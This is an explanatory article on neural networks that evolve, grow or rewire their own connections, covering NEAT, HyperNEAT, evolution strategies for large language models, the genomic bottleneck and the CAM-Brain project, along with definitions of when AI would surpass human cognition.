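# Neural networks that design their own connections, and whether they could outstrip human cognition

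## What does it mean for a neural network to design its own connections?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a function of the sum. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed units of roughly this kind in 1943, as a simplified model of nerve cells. A network's wiring is the pattern of which units connect to which. Its architecture is the wiring plus the kinds of unit or layer and their sizes.

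In most neural networks, people choose the architecture and training changes only the weights. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) contrasts this with animal nervous systems, which grow from a single cell without anyone designing the connections. For more than three decades, researchers have tried to automate the design of the architecture by evolving it, growing it, or letting it change while the network runs. Some people expect such systems to overtake human thinking one day, perhaps abruptly.

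### A small network by hand

A small network has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and one output unit that returns their weighted sum. The correct output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a task known as exclusive-or (XOR). Both weights start at 0.5. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The correct output is 1, so the squared error is 0.25.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For the weight on a, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −1, so increasing the weight reduces the error. For the weight on b, the slope is 0 because b was off. If each weight moves by a tenth of its slope, the weight on a rises to 0.6, the weight on b stays the same, and the squared error falls to 0.16.

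Many such steps over all four combinations of inputs bring both weights to 1/3. The network then outputs 1/3 in the two cases where the answer is 1, and 2/3 when both inputs are on and the answer is 0. No other pair of weights has a smaller total error.

The fault lies in the wiring, and adding a hidden unit, h, between the inputs and the output can fix it. The unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and passes on the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, so h is on only when both inputs are. If h connects to the output with weight −2 and the two original weights are set to 1, the output is a + b − 2h, which is right in all four cases.

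Gradient descent can find weights like these once the hidden unit is in place, but it cannot add the unit, because a missing connection has no weight to adjust. It can effectively remove a connection by reducing its weight to zero. A large, densely connected network can therefore end training with an effective wiring that nobody chose, so the line between training weights and designing wiring is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Even so, training selects only among the connections that the architecture supplied.

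### Three timescales

A neural network's connections can form without a designer during a search across many networks, while a single network grows, or while a network is in use. In *Born to Learn*, a review of networks that evolve and keep learning, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) call these three processes evolution, development and learning, a division that comes from biology.

An evolutionary algorithm ranks a population of candidates by a score called fitness, discards the worse ones and varies the better ones. Neuroevolution applies this to the weights, wiring or learning rules of neural networks. Evolution varies a description called the genome, from which each network is built. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, gives a simple example with 100 sets of weights. The algorithm keeps the best 20 and replaces the other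 80 by mixing the survivors and randomly changing some of their weights. The wiring stays fixed in this example, but if the genome also describes connections, the same process can add and remove them. Because it needs only a score and not gradients, it can compare networks of different sizes.

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the broader term for automatically searching a defined set of possible architectures, called the search space, for a good one. People set the limits of that space, and the search cannot find an architecture outside it, however long it runs. They also define the task and the fitness score, choose which mutations can occur, and decide how much computing to use. The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A single pass through the five-connection network above takes about ten FLOPs.

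Growth concerns one network at a time. In an experiment by Najarro and colleagues, a network grew from one unit to 2, 4, 5 and then 10 units over four cycles, ending with 33 weighted connections. It then balanced a pole on a moving cart, earning the full reward in all 100 trials. Each unit ran a copy of the same small program, which used information from neighbouring units to determine whether the unit would produce another and what weights the connections would have. The researchers supplied the one-unit seed, the number of cycles, the task and the reward, and a fixed convention determined which units served as inputs and outputs. The network's experience did not affect its growth. An evolutionary search with a population of 512 found the program that controlled the growth.

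In the third process, structural plasticity, a network adds and removes connections or units while it learns or acts. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) placed a simulated agent in a row of five cells with food at one end, and the food sometimes switched ends. As the agent foraged, its network formed connections towards the output unit for the side that currently held the food and removed connections towards the other. The number of units, the inputs, the outputs and the permitted routes between them stayed fixed. Evolution again found the rules for rewiring. Even for this small task, one run took about 7.7 million trials, with 256 candidates each tested three times per generation for 10,000 generations.

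The boundaries are unclear in places. Soltoggio and colleagues note that structural plasticity in brains occurs mainly during development but continues well into adulthood, and that it is often impossible to tell the two apart. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) calls any network that starts small and adds units "growing", and one that can also shrink "elastic". Its two early examples of growing networks work on different timescales. Cascade-correlation (1990) adds units while a single network trains, whereas NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, 2002) adds them over generations of networks.

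Networks therefore differ in how far they design their own connections. In an evolutionary search, an outside algorithm designs them. In growth, a program inside each unit does. Only in rewiring does the network's own activity change its connections, and even then people may write the rule. For example, *FlowGenesis* (2026) describes a method that adds and removes units during training according to changes in their activity, using explicit criteria that its designers set in advance. With language models, one AI system can also write the architecture of another. If each system helps build a better one, which then does the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In all these cases, people usually still set the task. Research on open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new and learnable things with no fixed end point, tries to loosen that restriction.

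### Direct and indirect encoding

A direct encoding is a genome that lists every connection in the network separately. NEAT works this way. According to *Indirect encodings*, another chapter of the same textbook, researchers have mostly used NEAT for small networks, with up to a few thousand connections.

An indirect encoding is a genome that contains rules or a function that generates many connections. One rule can wire all four legs of a walking robot, whereas a direct encoding would have to evolve each leg's wiring separately. The encoding is developmental if its rules grow the network step by step, as in the pole-balancing experiment. Biology also relies on compact rules, since the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. *TRON* (2026) argues that NEAT's one-to-one listing is impractical for modern deep architectures, but that a single function can generate a large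 network from a small genome.

The choice of encoding can matter substantially even when the task and the algorithm are the same. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) compares networks evolved from rewriting rules with networks whose genome was a plain table of connections, in a simulated search for food. After 1,000 generations, the rule-based populations reached a mean maximum of 3,802 food items and the table-based ones 1,388. When genomes were generated by the rules but converted to tables before evolution began, the figure was only 1,954, so most of the gain came from applying mutation and crossover to the rules rather than from a better starting point. In an unfamiliar maze, the gap was proportionally wider, at 2,455 against 422. These results come from one artificial environment and the ratios may not hold elsewhere, but they show that the person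 who picks the encoding influences what evolution is likely to find.

### Turing's unorganised machines

The idea of letting chance and training determine a network's connections is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent machinery*, Turing (1948) defined an "unorganised machine" as a network of simple units connected largely at random, and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is such a machine. The report was not published until 1969.

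In the simplest version, each unit performed one logical operation on two inputs. In another, every connection contained a kind of switch that outside interference could set, so training changed which connections worked, whereas later practice came to adjust their weights. Turing held that with enough units and suitable interference, such a machine could do whatever a general-purpose computer can. He also discussed education by rewards and punishments, and in one case worked through the process on paper until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed.

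Two years earlier, Turing had written to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that the brain may work by growing new nerve fibres, and that the ACE computer could still model this. The model's wiring would be data in the computer's memory, which could change while the hardware stayed the same. Nearly all the networks in this field still work this way.

The 1948 report also names three kinds of search: intellectual, cultural and "genetical". Genetical search looks for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Turing thus had both parts of neuroevolution, a network without planned wiring and a search modeled on natural selection, but the report describes no experiment that combines them.

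### What it would take to outstrip human cognition

Whether self-designing networks could exceed human ability is a separate question from whether they would do so suddenly. A method that improved a little each year might pass the human level after a century. A system might also improve very fast for a month and then stop far below a child's ability. Evidence about the pace of improvement is therefore weak evidence about the final level, and vice versa.

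Outstripping human cognition requires more than beating people at one task. Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Neural Networks* that evolution helped to design networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph with an error of 2.19 years, against three to four years for human judges. The search began from existing human-made architectures, and the resulting networks only estimate age. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system of roughly median human intelligence, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This breadth requirement excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

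Whether a network outstrips human cognition also depends on which humans it is compared with. The "Levels of AGI" scale, summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), places systems at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, with a top level for those that outperform everyone. These percentiles need a real comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An average member of that sample is much easier to outperform than the best specialist in each subject, and a whole scientific community is harder still.

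*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 100% against a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from the batteries psychologists give people. AI systems at the time had a narrower range of abilities than such an adult but were far better at some tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a precise reference group, but finds it unclear whether a system need only answer prompts or must also act on its own. The scale also cannot measure how far a system surpasses human cognition, because a full score means only that it matches the adult.

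The Legg-Hutter score, which *From AGI to ASI* also discusses, is not capped at human performance. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. In the standard version, each task has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count most. No algorithm can calculate K for every task, which makes the score more useful as a definition than as a test.

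Another proposal is to measure how quickly and efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than compare it with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for this measure on the grounds that human abilities are themselves a specialised collection. The measure suits networks that rewire themselves, since fast adaptation is the main advantage their designers hope for. But a system that learns simple tasks quickly may never master hard ones, so speed of learning cannot replace a test of what the system can eventually do. The strictest workable reading of "outstrip human cognition" is that a system does better than any individual person on virtually every cognitive task, under the same conditions.

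A rapid jump is a rise from about median human level to that point within a year or two, at a pace well above the earlier trend. Without the comparison to the trend, self-design could get credit for progress that was already fast for other reasons, such as larger computers. The choice of test can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a system's ability rises from zero by one point a year, and every task in a test requires an ability close to 5. The score will stay near zero until about year 4 and be near full marks by year 6, although the ability rose at the same rate throughout. To tell a real jump from this effect, a test needs tasks that range from very easy to well beyond what any person can do.

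## How does evolution build a network one connection at a time?

NEAT starts with almost no wiring, and evolution adds to it piece by piece. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced the method to test whether evolving the wiring along with the weights has any advantage over evolving the weights alone. The evidence at the time was mixed. Cellular Encoding, which grew networks by simulated cell division, had solved the hardest version of a standard balancing task. Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), a method with fixed wiring, then solved it five times faster by restarting with a random number of hidden units whenever it got stuck.

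The networks in NEAT's first generation have no hidden units. Their inputs connect directly to their outputs, and they differ only in their weights. Each network's genome includes a list of its connections. Each entry in the list, called a gene, records which two units the connection joins, its weight, whether it is active, and a serial number.

Most mutations change weights, but two rarer kinds change the wiring. The first adds a connection with a random weight between two units that had none. The second puts a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. It switches off the old connection and adds one into the new unit with a weight of 1 and one out of it with the old connection's weight. The signal travels much as it did before, so the mutation does little immediate damage.

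### Crossing networks with different wiring

Crossover combines the genomes of two parents, which is awkward for neural networks because many genomes can describe the same network. Suppose three hidden units, A, B and C, do different jobs. Their order in the genome does not affect what the network computes, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equivalent genomes. Crossing one that lists A, B, C with one that lists C, B, A can produce C, B, C, which has no unit to do A's job. With n hidden units there are n! possible orders, and parents with different wiring are even harder to line up.

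NEAT lines up the parents' genes by their origin. Whenever a mutation creates a connection, the program gives it the next number from a single counter, and all descendants inherit that number unchanged. If the same connection arises twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Genes with the same number therefore describe the same connection, even if their weights now differ. In crossover, the offspring takes each matching gene from either parent at random and the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

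### Species that protect new structure

New structure usually lowers fitness at first, because its weights have not had time to adjust. In open competition it would soon disappear. NEAT therefore groups similar genomes into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. The distance between two genomes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

D is the number of disjoint genes, which are unmatched genes whose serial numbers fall within the other genome's range. E is the number of excess genes, whose numbers lie beyond that range. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, though it can be set to 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. W is the average difference in weight between matching genes. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ determine how much each term counts, and in most experiments they were 1, 1 and 0.4.

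For example, take one genome with genes 1 to 5 and 8, and another with genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, and genes 9 and 10 are excess. If the matching weights differ by 0.5 on average, and N is 1, the distance is 2 + 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.2. The usual threshold for belonging to the same species was 3, so these two networks would be in different species.

NEAT also divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. These adjusted scores add up to the species' average fitness, and NEAT gives each species offspring in proportion to that average, so a species doesn't get more offspring just by being large. If a species' best fitness does not improve for 15 generations, it stops reproducing.

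### How NEAT solves XOR

The XOR task shows why a method that starts without hidden units has to be able to add them. Without a hidden unit, the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, a and b. Switching a from 0 to 1 changes that sum by the weight on a, whatever b is. But XOR requires the switch to raise the output when b is 0 and lower it when b is 1, so the weight would have to be both positive and negative. Adding a constant to the sum does not help, and neither does passing the sum through NEAT's S-shaped function, which always rises with its input.

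An add-unit mutation on the connection from a to the output adds the missing unit, h, and switches off the direct connection. The network can't solve the task yet, because h receives input only from a. Another mutation has to connect b to h, and the direct connection from a has to be switched back on. Otherwise a could affect the output only through h, and its influence would again have the same sign for both values of b. Crossover can restore the direct connection, since a gene that is off in either parent has a 25% chance of being on in the offspring. The network then has the same five connections as the hand-built XOR network in the previous section, and mutations can adjust the weights.

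Stanley and Miikkulainen ran the task 100 times with populations of 150, and NEAT found a working network every time. On average, it evaluated 4,755 networks over 32 generations, and the worst run took 13,459 networks. The average solution had 2.35 hidden units and 7.48 active connections, and 22 runs found the minimum of one hidden unit. Starting small kept the networks small, but thousands of trials is a lot for a task with four cases.

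### Two poles on a cart

Double pole balancing is a harder task in which a network pushes a cart along a 4.8-metre track to keep two hinged poles upright, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. In the easier version, the network receives the speeds of the cart and poles as well as their positions. NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average, compared with 80,000 for a conventional fixed-wiring method and 3,800 for ESP. The difference from ESP was not statistically significant, but NEAT's networks had at most four hidden units, while the networks with fixed wiring had ten.

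In the harder version, the network receives no speeds, so it needs connections that loop back to carry information from one moment to the next. NEAT took 33,184 evaluations, ESP 169,466 and Cellular Encoding 840,000, and the resulting networks coped about equally well with 625 new starting positions. ESP had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never did. When restarts are left out, the two progressed at similar rates, so evolving the wiring helped by keeping the search out of dead ends. Novelty search later tackled the problem of dead ends by rewarding new behaviour instead of fitness.

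One of NEAT's solutions was unusually compact, with a single hidden unit connected to itself. This unit detected whether the poles were falling towards each other or apart, so the network didn't need to compute each pole's speed separately.

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the easier pole task to see which parts mattered. The averages below exclude runs that failed to find a solution within 1,000 generations.

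| Version of NEAT | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random initial wiring | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random initial wiring, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, ten hidden units from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

Crossover was the hardest part to make work and contributed least. The effect of species is harder to isolate because the version without them had to begin with random wiring. If it had started without hidden units, no new structure would have survived. Compared with a version that also began with random wiring but kept species, it needed only about a tenth more evaluations, but its failure rate was 25% rather than 5%. The version without growth did worst, yet ESP solved the same task with fixed wiring in 3,800 evaluations. The failures of the version without growth are therefore better evidence that NEAT's parts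 depend on each other than that fixed wiring is a poor choice in general.

### How much can wiring do alone?

NEAT evolves wiring and weights together, so its results do not show how much of a network's ability comes from the wiring. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for wiring that works almost regardless of the weights. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network with that weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. They mostly selected networks with a high average score and few connections. The mutations resembled NEAT's, except that one could change the function a hidden unit applies to the sum of its inputs, for example to a step, a sine wave or a bell curve.

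In one task, the network had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The best evolved network scored 515 on average with a random shared weight, 723 with the best shared weight, and 932 after each weight was trained separately. A hand-designed network scored 7, 8 and 918 under the same conditions. The pattern was similar for a simulated walker and a racing car, although the hand-designed network was slightly better in both after full training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, evolved networks recognised about 92% of the images without weight training, where guessing would get about 10%.

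So wiring can hold a large part of a solution, but these networks didn't rely on wiring alone. When each connection got its own random weight, the score on the pole task fell to 57. The networks depended on their weights being consistent, especially in sign, which a shared weight guarantees. Evolution also selected the units' functions, and in the racing task a separately trained network had already reduced the image to 16 numbers.

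*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) addressed the case where this approach had failed, when each connection has its own random weight. Its method starts from a standard architecture and never changes the weights. Instead, gradient descent adjusts a score for each connection, and only the highest-scoring connections are active. This can find a good subnetwork for one particular set of random weights. It also avoids part of the difficulty in the XOR example, because gradient descent can raise the score of an inactive connection, although it can't add connections that the supplied architecture lacks.

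### Why direct encoding scales badly

If any unit may connect to any unit, including itself, n units have n² possible connections. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2^(n²) possible wirings. Ten units have 100 possible connections and about 10³⁰ wirings. A thousand units have a million possible connections, and a million units have a trillion. Gaier and Ha put the human brain at 90 billion neurons and 150 trillion synapses. By the same count, its neurons could form about 8 × 10²¹ connections, of which roughly one in 50 million exists.

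Some early methods stored the whole n × n table of connections in the genome, which meant fixing the maximum number of units in advance. NEAT lists only the connections that exist, so its genomes are far shorter. But each connection still has to arise by mutation and then acquire a useful weight. In most of the original experiments, an offspring had a 5% chance of gaining a connection and a 3% chance of gaining a unit, which adds one active connection overall. Together, these mutations add 0.08 connections per generation on average. At that rate, a network would need about 12.5 million generations to reach a million connections, unless selection strongly favoured the fastest-growing lineages.

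More weights also make the search harder. Stanley (2004) points out in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* that evolution may fail to find a network that solves a task even when one exists, because so many connections need the right values at once.

NEAT is also hard to run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks. GPUs work best when they apply the same operation to many blocks of numbers of the same shape, and NEAT's networks all have different shapes. *TensorNEAT* (2025) converts the networks into blocks of uniform shape so that a GPU can run the whole population at once. This makes each generation faster but doesn't reduce the number of possible wirings.

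Many researchers have therefore moved away from evolving single connections. HyperNEAT evolves a function that generates the connections, and evolutionary searches for image classifiers usually assemble larger building blocks. Some researchers still evolve individual networks in NEAT's style. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) describes a method that evolves the wiring between trials, while the weights adapt to reward during each trial.

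### Evolution with billions of weights

Evolution strategies (ES) can now train large language models (LLMs), networks with billions of weights that learn to predict text. ES methods change the weights but not the wiring, which people designed.

Developers often finish training an LLM with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and gradient descent makes the highly scored ones more likely. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used random changes to the weights instead. In each round they tested 30 variants of a model, each with a little random noise added to every weight. They then updated the original model:

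new θ = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, N is the number of variants and α sets the size of the step. εᵢ is the noise in variant i before scaling, and Zᵢ is that variant's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The update moves the weights towards the noise in variants that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below, and all the variants are then discarded.

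The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. With the same number of evaluations, two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it by 17.9 and 21.4 points. On the smallest model, ES raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got above 0.5%.

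The advantage has been much smaller on ordinary mathematics. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a follow-up from Cognizant, whose AI lab led the original work, describes ES as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematical reasoning. In *DART-ES* (2026), standard ES averaged 72.07% over five models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while a version of GRPO that trains only a small set of added weights averaged 72.42%. Much of the large gap on Countdown may therefore be specific to that task.

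### Why 30 variants are enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model kept improving even during long stretches of training when all 30 of its random variants scored worse than the model they came from. Thirty samples also seem far too few for a space with billions of dimensions.

Their explanation is geometric. In so many dimensions, random noise vectors have almost the same length, so the noise lowers every variant's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences between scores show which directions lead uphill, toward higher scores. Averaging over the variants keeps the uphill part and shrinks the rest. In a simplified model of the update, the expected uphill step is α and the typical sideways step is α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of variants.

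With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the sideways step is still about 15,000 times as long as the uphill one. But at the settings in these experiments, the whole step is only about an eleventh as long as the noise added to each variant. If harm grows with the square of the distance, as it does near a smooth peak, the step causes less than 1% as much harm as that noise.

In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, Dailey and colleagues reduced the noise until some variants beat the original model, but training became much slower. Following only the best variant also worked less well than averaging all 30. ES at this scale is therefore closer to gradient descent than to NEAT, which depends on finding good individuals and keeping their genes.

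### Costs and side effects

ES needs more answers from the model than reinforcement learning does, but each answer takes less computation because ES doesn't compute gradients. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, with ES and ten with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On a model with about 3 billion weights, ES generated 90,000 answers and GRPO 19,200, yet GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

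Training times are also close. In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026), 24 updates to a 4-billion-weight model took 81.5 GPU-hours with standard ES and 91.2 with full GRPO. The version of GRPO that trains only added weights took 80.2 GPU-hours and reached 87.1% accuracy, against 89.3% for ES. These results are useful, but they fall far short of a tenfold saving.

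Researchers disagree about whether ES erases abilities a model already had. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can, a risk Qiu and colleagues had not examined thoroughly. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the earlier findings mainly to overfitting, or fitting the training problems too closely, and reports that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether ES causes less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

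### Larger populations and training from scratch

Larger populations need a lot of memory, because every variant needs its own noise for every weight. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved much of this problem with a method named EGGROLL. In its simplest form, EGGROLL builds the noise for an m × n table of weights by multiplying a column of m random numbers by a row of n. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the variants can share most of their computation. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a 14-billion-weight model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one.

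The shortcut usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that it increases the variance of the estimated update by only 0.098% for tables of that size, although they constructed a case in which it pushes the weights away from the best solution. EGGROLL normally tests each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi instead tested each pattern once and compared it with the rest of the population. In the same training time, this improved GSM8K accuracy by 14.1 points for an 8-billion-weight model and 7.9 points for a 14-billion-weight one.

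ES can also train designs that do not suit gradient descent, because it needs only a score. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch that calculates only with integers. With a population of 1,048,576, the model's prediction error fell to 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, with the same number of layers and the same width reached 3.58 when trained with plain gradient descent. The evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours to train, and people had still designed its wiring.

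## How can a short set of rules grow a whole network?

NEAT's genome lists every connection in the network. The human genome is far too short to do this for the brain, a mismatch that Zador (2019) calls the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning*. He argues that the genome must instead contain rules for wiring the brain. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to grow artificial networks from similarly compact rules.

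### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each can carry two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador takes the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

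That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it stored nothing else. The list would also leave out the connections' strengths.

Small nervous systems don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A table of which neurons connect to which would have 302² ≈ 91,000 one-bit entries. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, which is more than enough for the table. The worm's wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

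For larger brains, a rule can replace the list. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size, although such a grid wouldn't do much. Inherited rules must produce much more capable networks, because animals are born with elaborate skills. One of Zador's examples is deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind their biological parents dig.

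The calculation shows that the genome can't list every connection, but not how much of the wiring the genome determines, because chance and experience can settle the rest. It also gives engineers no direct reason to copy biology, because a computer can store every weight of a large network. Zador's reason for copying it is that a small genome may force evolution to find general rules that would work in new situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so a small genome may be an advantage and not just a constraint. But even a genome 40 times larger would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection.

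### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small network can store the weights of a much larger one. Every unit in the large network has a label made of zeros and ones. The small network, which serves as the genome, receives the labels of two units and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected units produces all the weights.

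For the MNIST digits, the large network had 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks in turn. The large network learned from 10,000 images, the small one learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy became the starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, a genome of 1,973 numbers could generate a network that recognised 94% of new digits with no further training, compared with 98% for a large network trained in the ordinary way. A genome of only 613 numbers, about a thousandth of the large network's size, still gave 79%.

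When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, so the genome had encoded how the weights were arranged, not just their typical sizes. The method also worked on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a genome 92 times smaller than the network produced 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. In the video game *BeamRider*, the generated network played almost as well as a trained one even when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

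The results are less clear on whether a bottleneck makes later learning faster, as Zador had suggested it might. On CIFAR-10, the generated networks started at a higher accuracy but then improved at the same rate as networks that had started from random weights. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of a similar task with pictures of clothing. In other cases compression did help:

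- When the researchers reused only the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network to read house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data. A direct copy of the layer took 4.8.
- In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, ordinary training often produced agents that tumbled or slid along on their backs. Agents from a genome about a fifth of the network's size ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

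People chose the layers and the number of units in these experiments, and gradient descent trained both networks, so neither evolution nor growth played a part. What the large network learned in one round also went directly into the genome for the next, whereas animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. The experiments show that compact descriptions of capable networks exist, but not that evolution can find them. Large networks are also highly redundant. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy.

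### From dividing cells to positions in space

Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from 1992, was an early method for growing a network. Its genome is a branching tree of instructions, and growth starts with one cell connected to the network's inputs and outputs. Each cell follows its own path down the tree. One instruction splits a cell into two that both keep all of its connections. Another splits it into two cells in sequence. The first keeps the incoming connections, the second keeps the outgoing ones, and a new connection runs from the first to the second. Other instructions change weights or end growth. A cell can return to the top of the tree, so a short genome can build the same structure many times.

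This compactness makes some mutations change the network more than others, because a change near the top of the tree alters everything that grows from that point. That may be one reason cellular encoding needed about 25 times as many evaluations as NEAT on the harder pole-balancing task.

HyperNEAT, introduced in 2009, generates a network without growing it step by step. The designer gives every unit a position, and a function calculates the weight of each connection from the positions of the two units it joins. The function is itself a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which NEAT evolves. The CPPN's units can use functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which help it produce repeated and symmetrical patterns.

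For example, suppose that the units lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the weight between units at positions x₁ and x₂ is

w = 1 − 2|x₁ − x₂|

Units close together then have weights near 1, units half the line's length apart have a weight of 0, and units at opposite ends have a weight of −1. Each unit excites its neighbours and inhibits distant units. The formula gives nine weights for three units and a million for a thousand units, with no change to the genome. A single mutation can also adjust all the weights at once.

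The designer still has to choose the units' positions, which determine what patterns the function can use. An extension from 2012, evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT, also uses the evolved function to place the hidden units.

Other researchers kept the idea of growth and based it on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which determines each cell's next state using only its current state and those of its neighbours. John von Neumann studied such grids while looking for a machine that could copy itself. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a trained neural network. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* describes one by Google researcher Alexander Mordvintsev that grows a picture of a butterfly and regrows a wing after damage. It needs no separate repair mechanism because the cells next to the damage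 keep applying the growth rule.

HyperNCA (2022) used a neural cellular automaton to grow a three-dimensional block of numbers, which became the weights of a network that controlled an agent. Najarro and colleagues point out that this conversion ignored the network's wiring. Their own method applies the same idea directly to the network.

### CAM-Brain and the billion-unit forecast

The most ambitious attempt to grow networks was the CAM-Brain project, which Hugo de Garis began in 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. He aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion units by 2001. "CAM" stood for cellular automata machine, a type of computer that updates large grids of cells quickly.

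De Garis explains the method in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996). A circuit begins as a short trail, three cells wide. Growth signals move along the middle of the trail, and each signal that reaches the end makes the trail extend, turn or fork. Where trails collide, they can form connections. The genome is the sequence of growth signals, and evolution changes only this sequence. After growth, the same trails carry the network's activity. A signal weakens as it travels from a connection to the receiving unit, so the distance it travels acts as the connection's weight.

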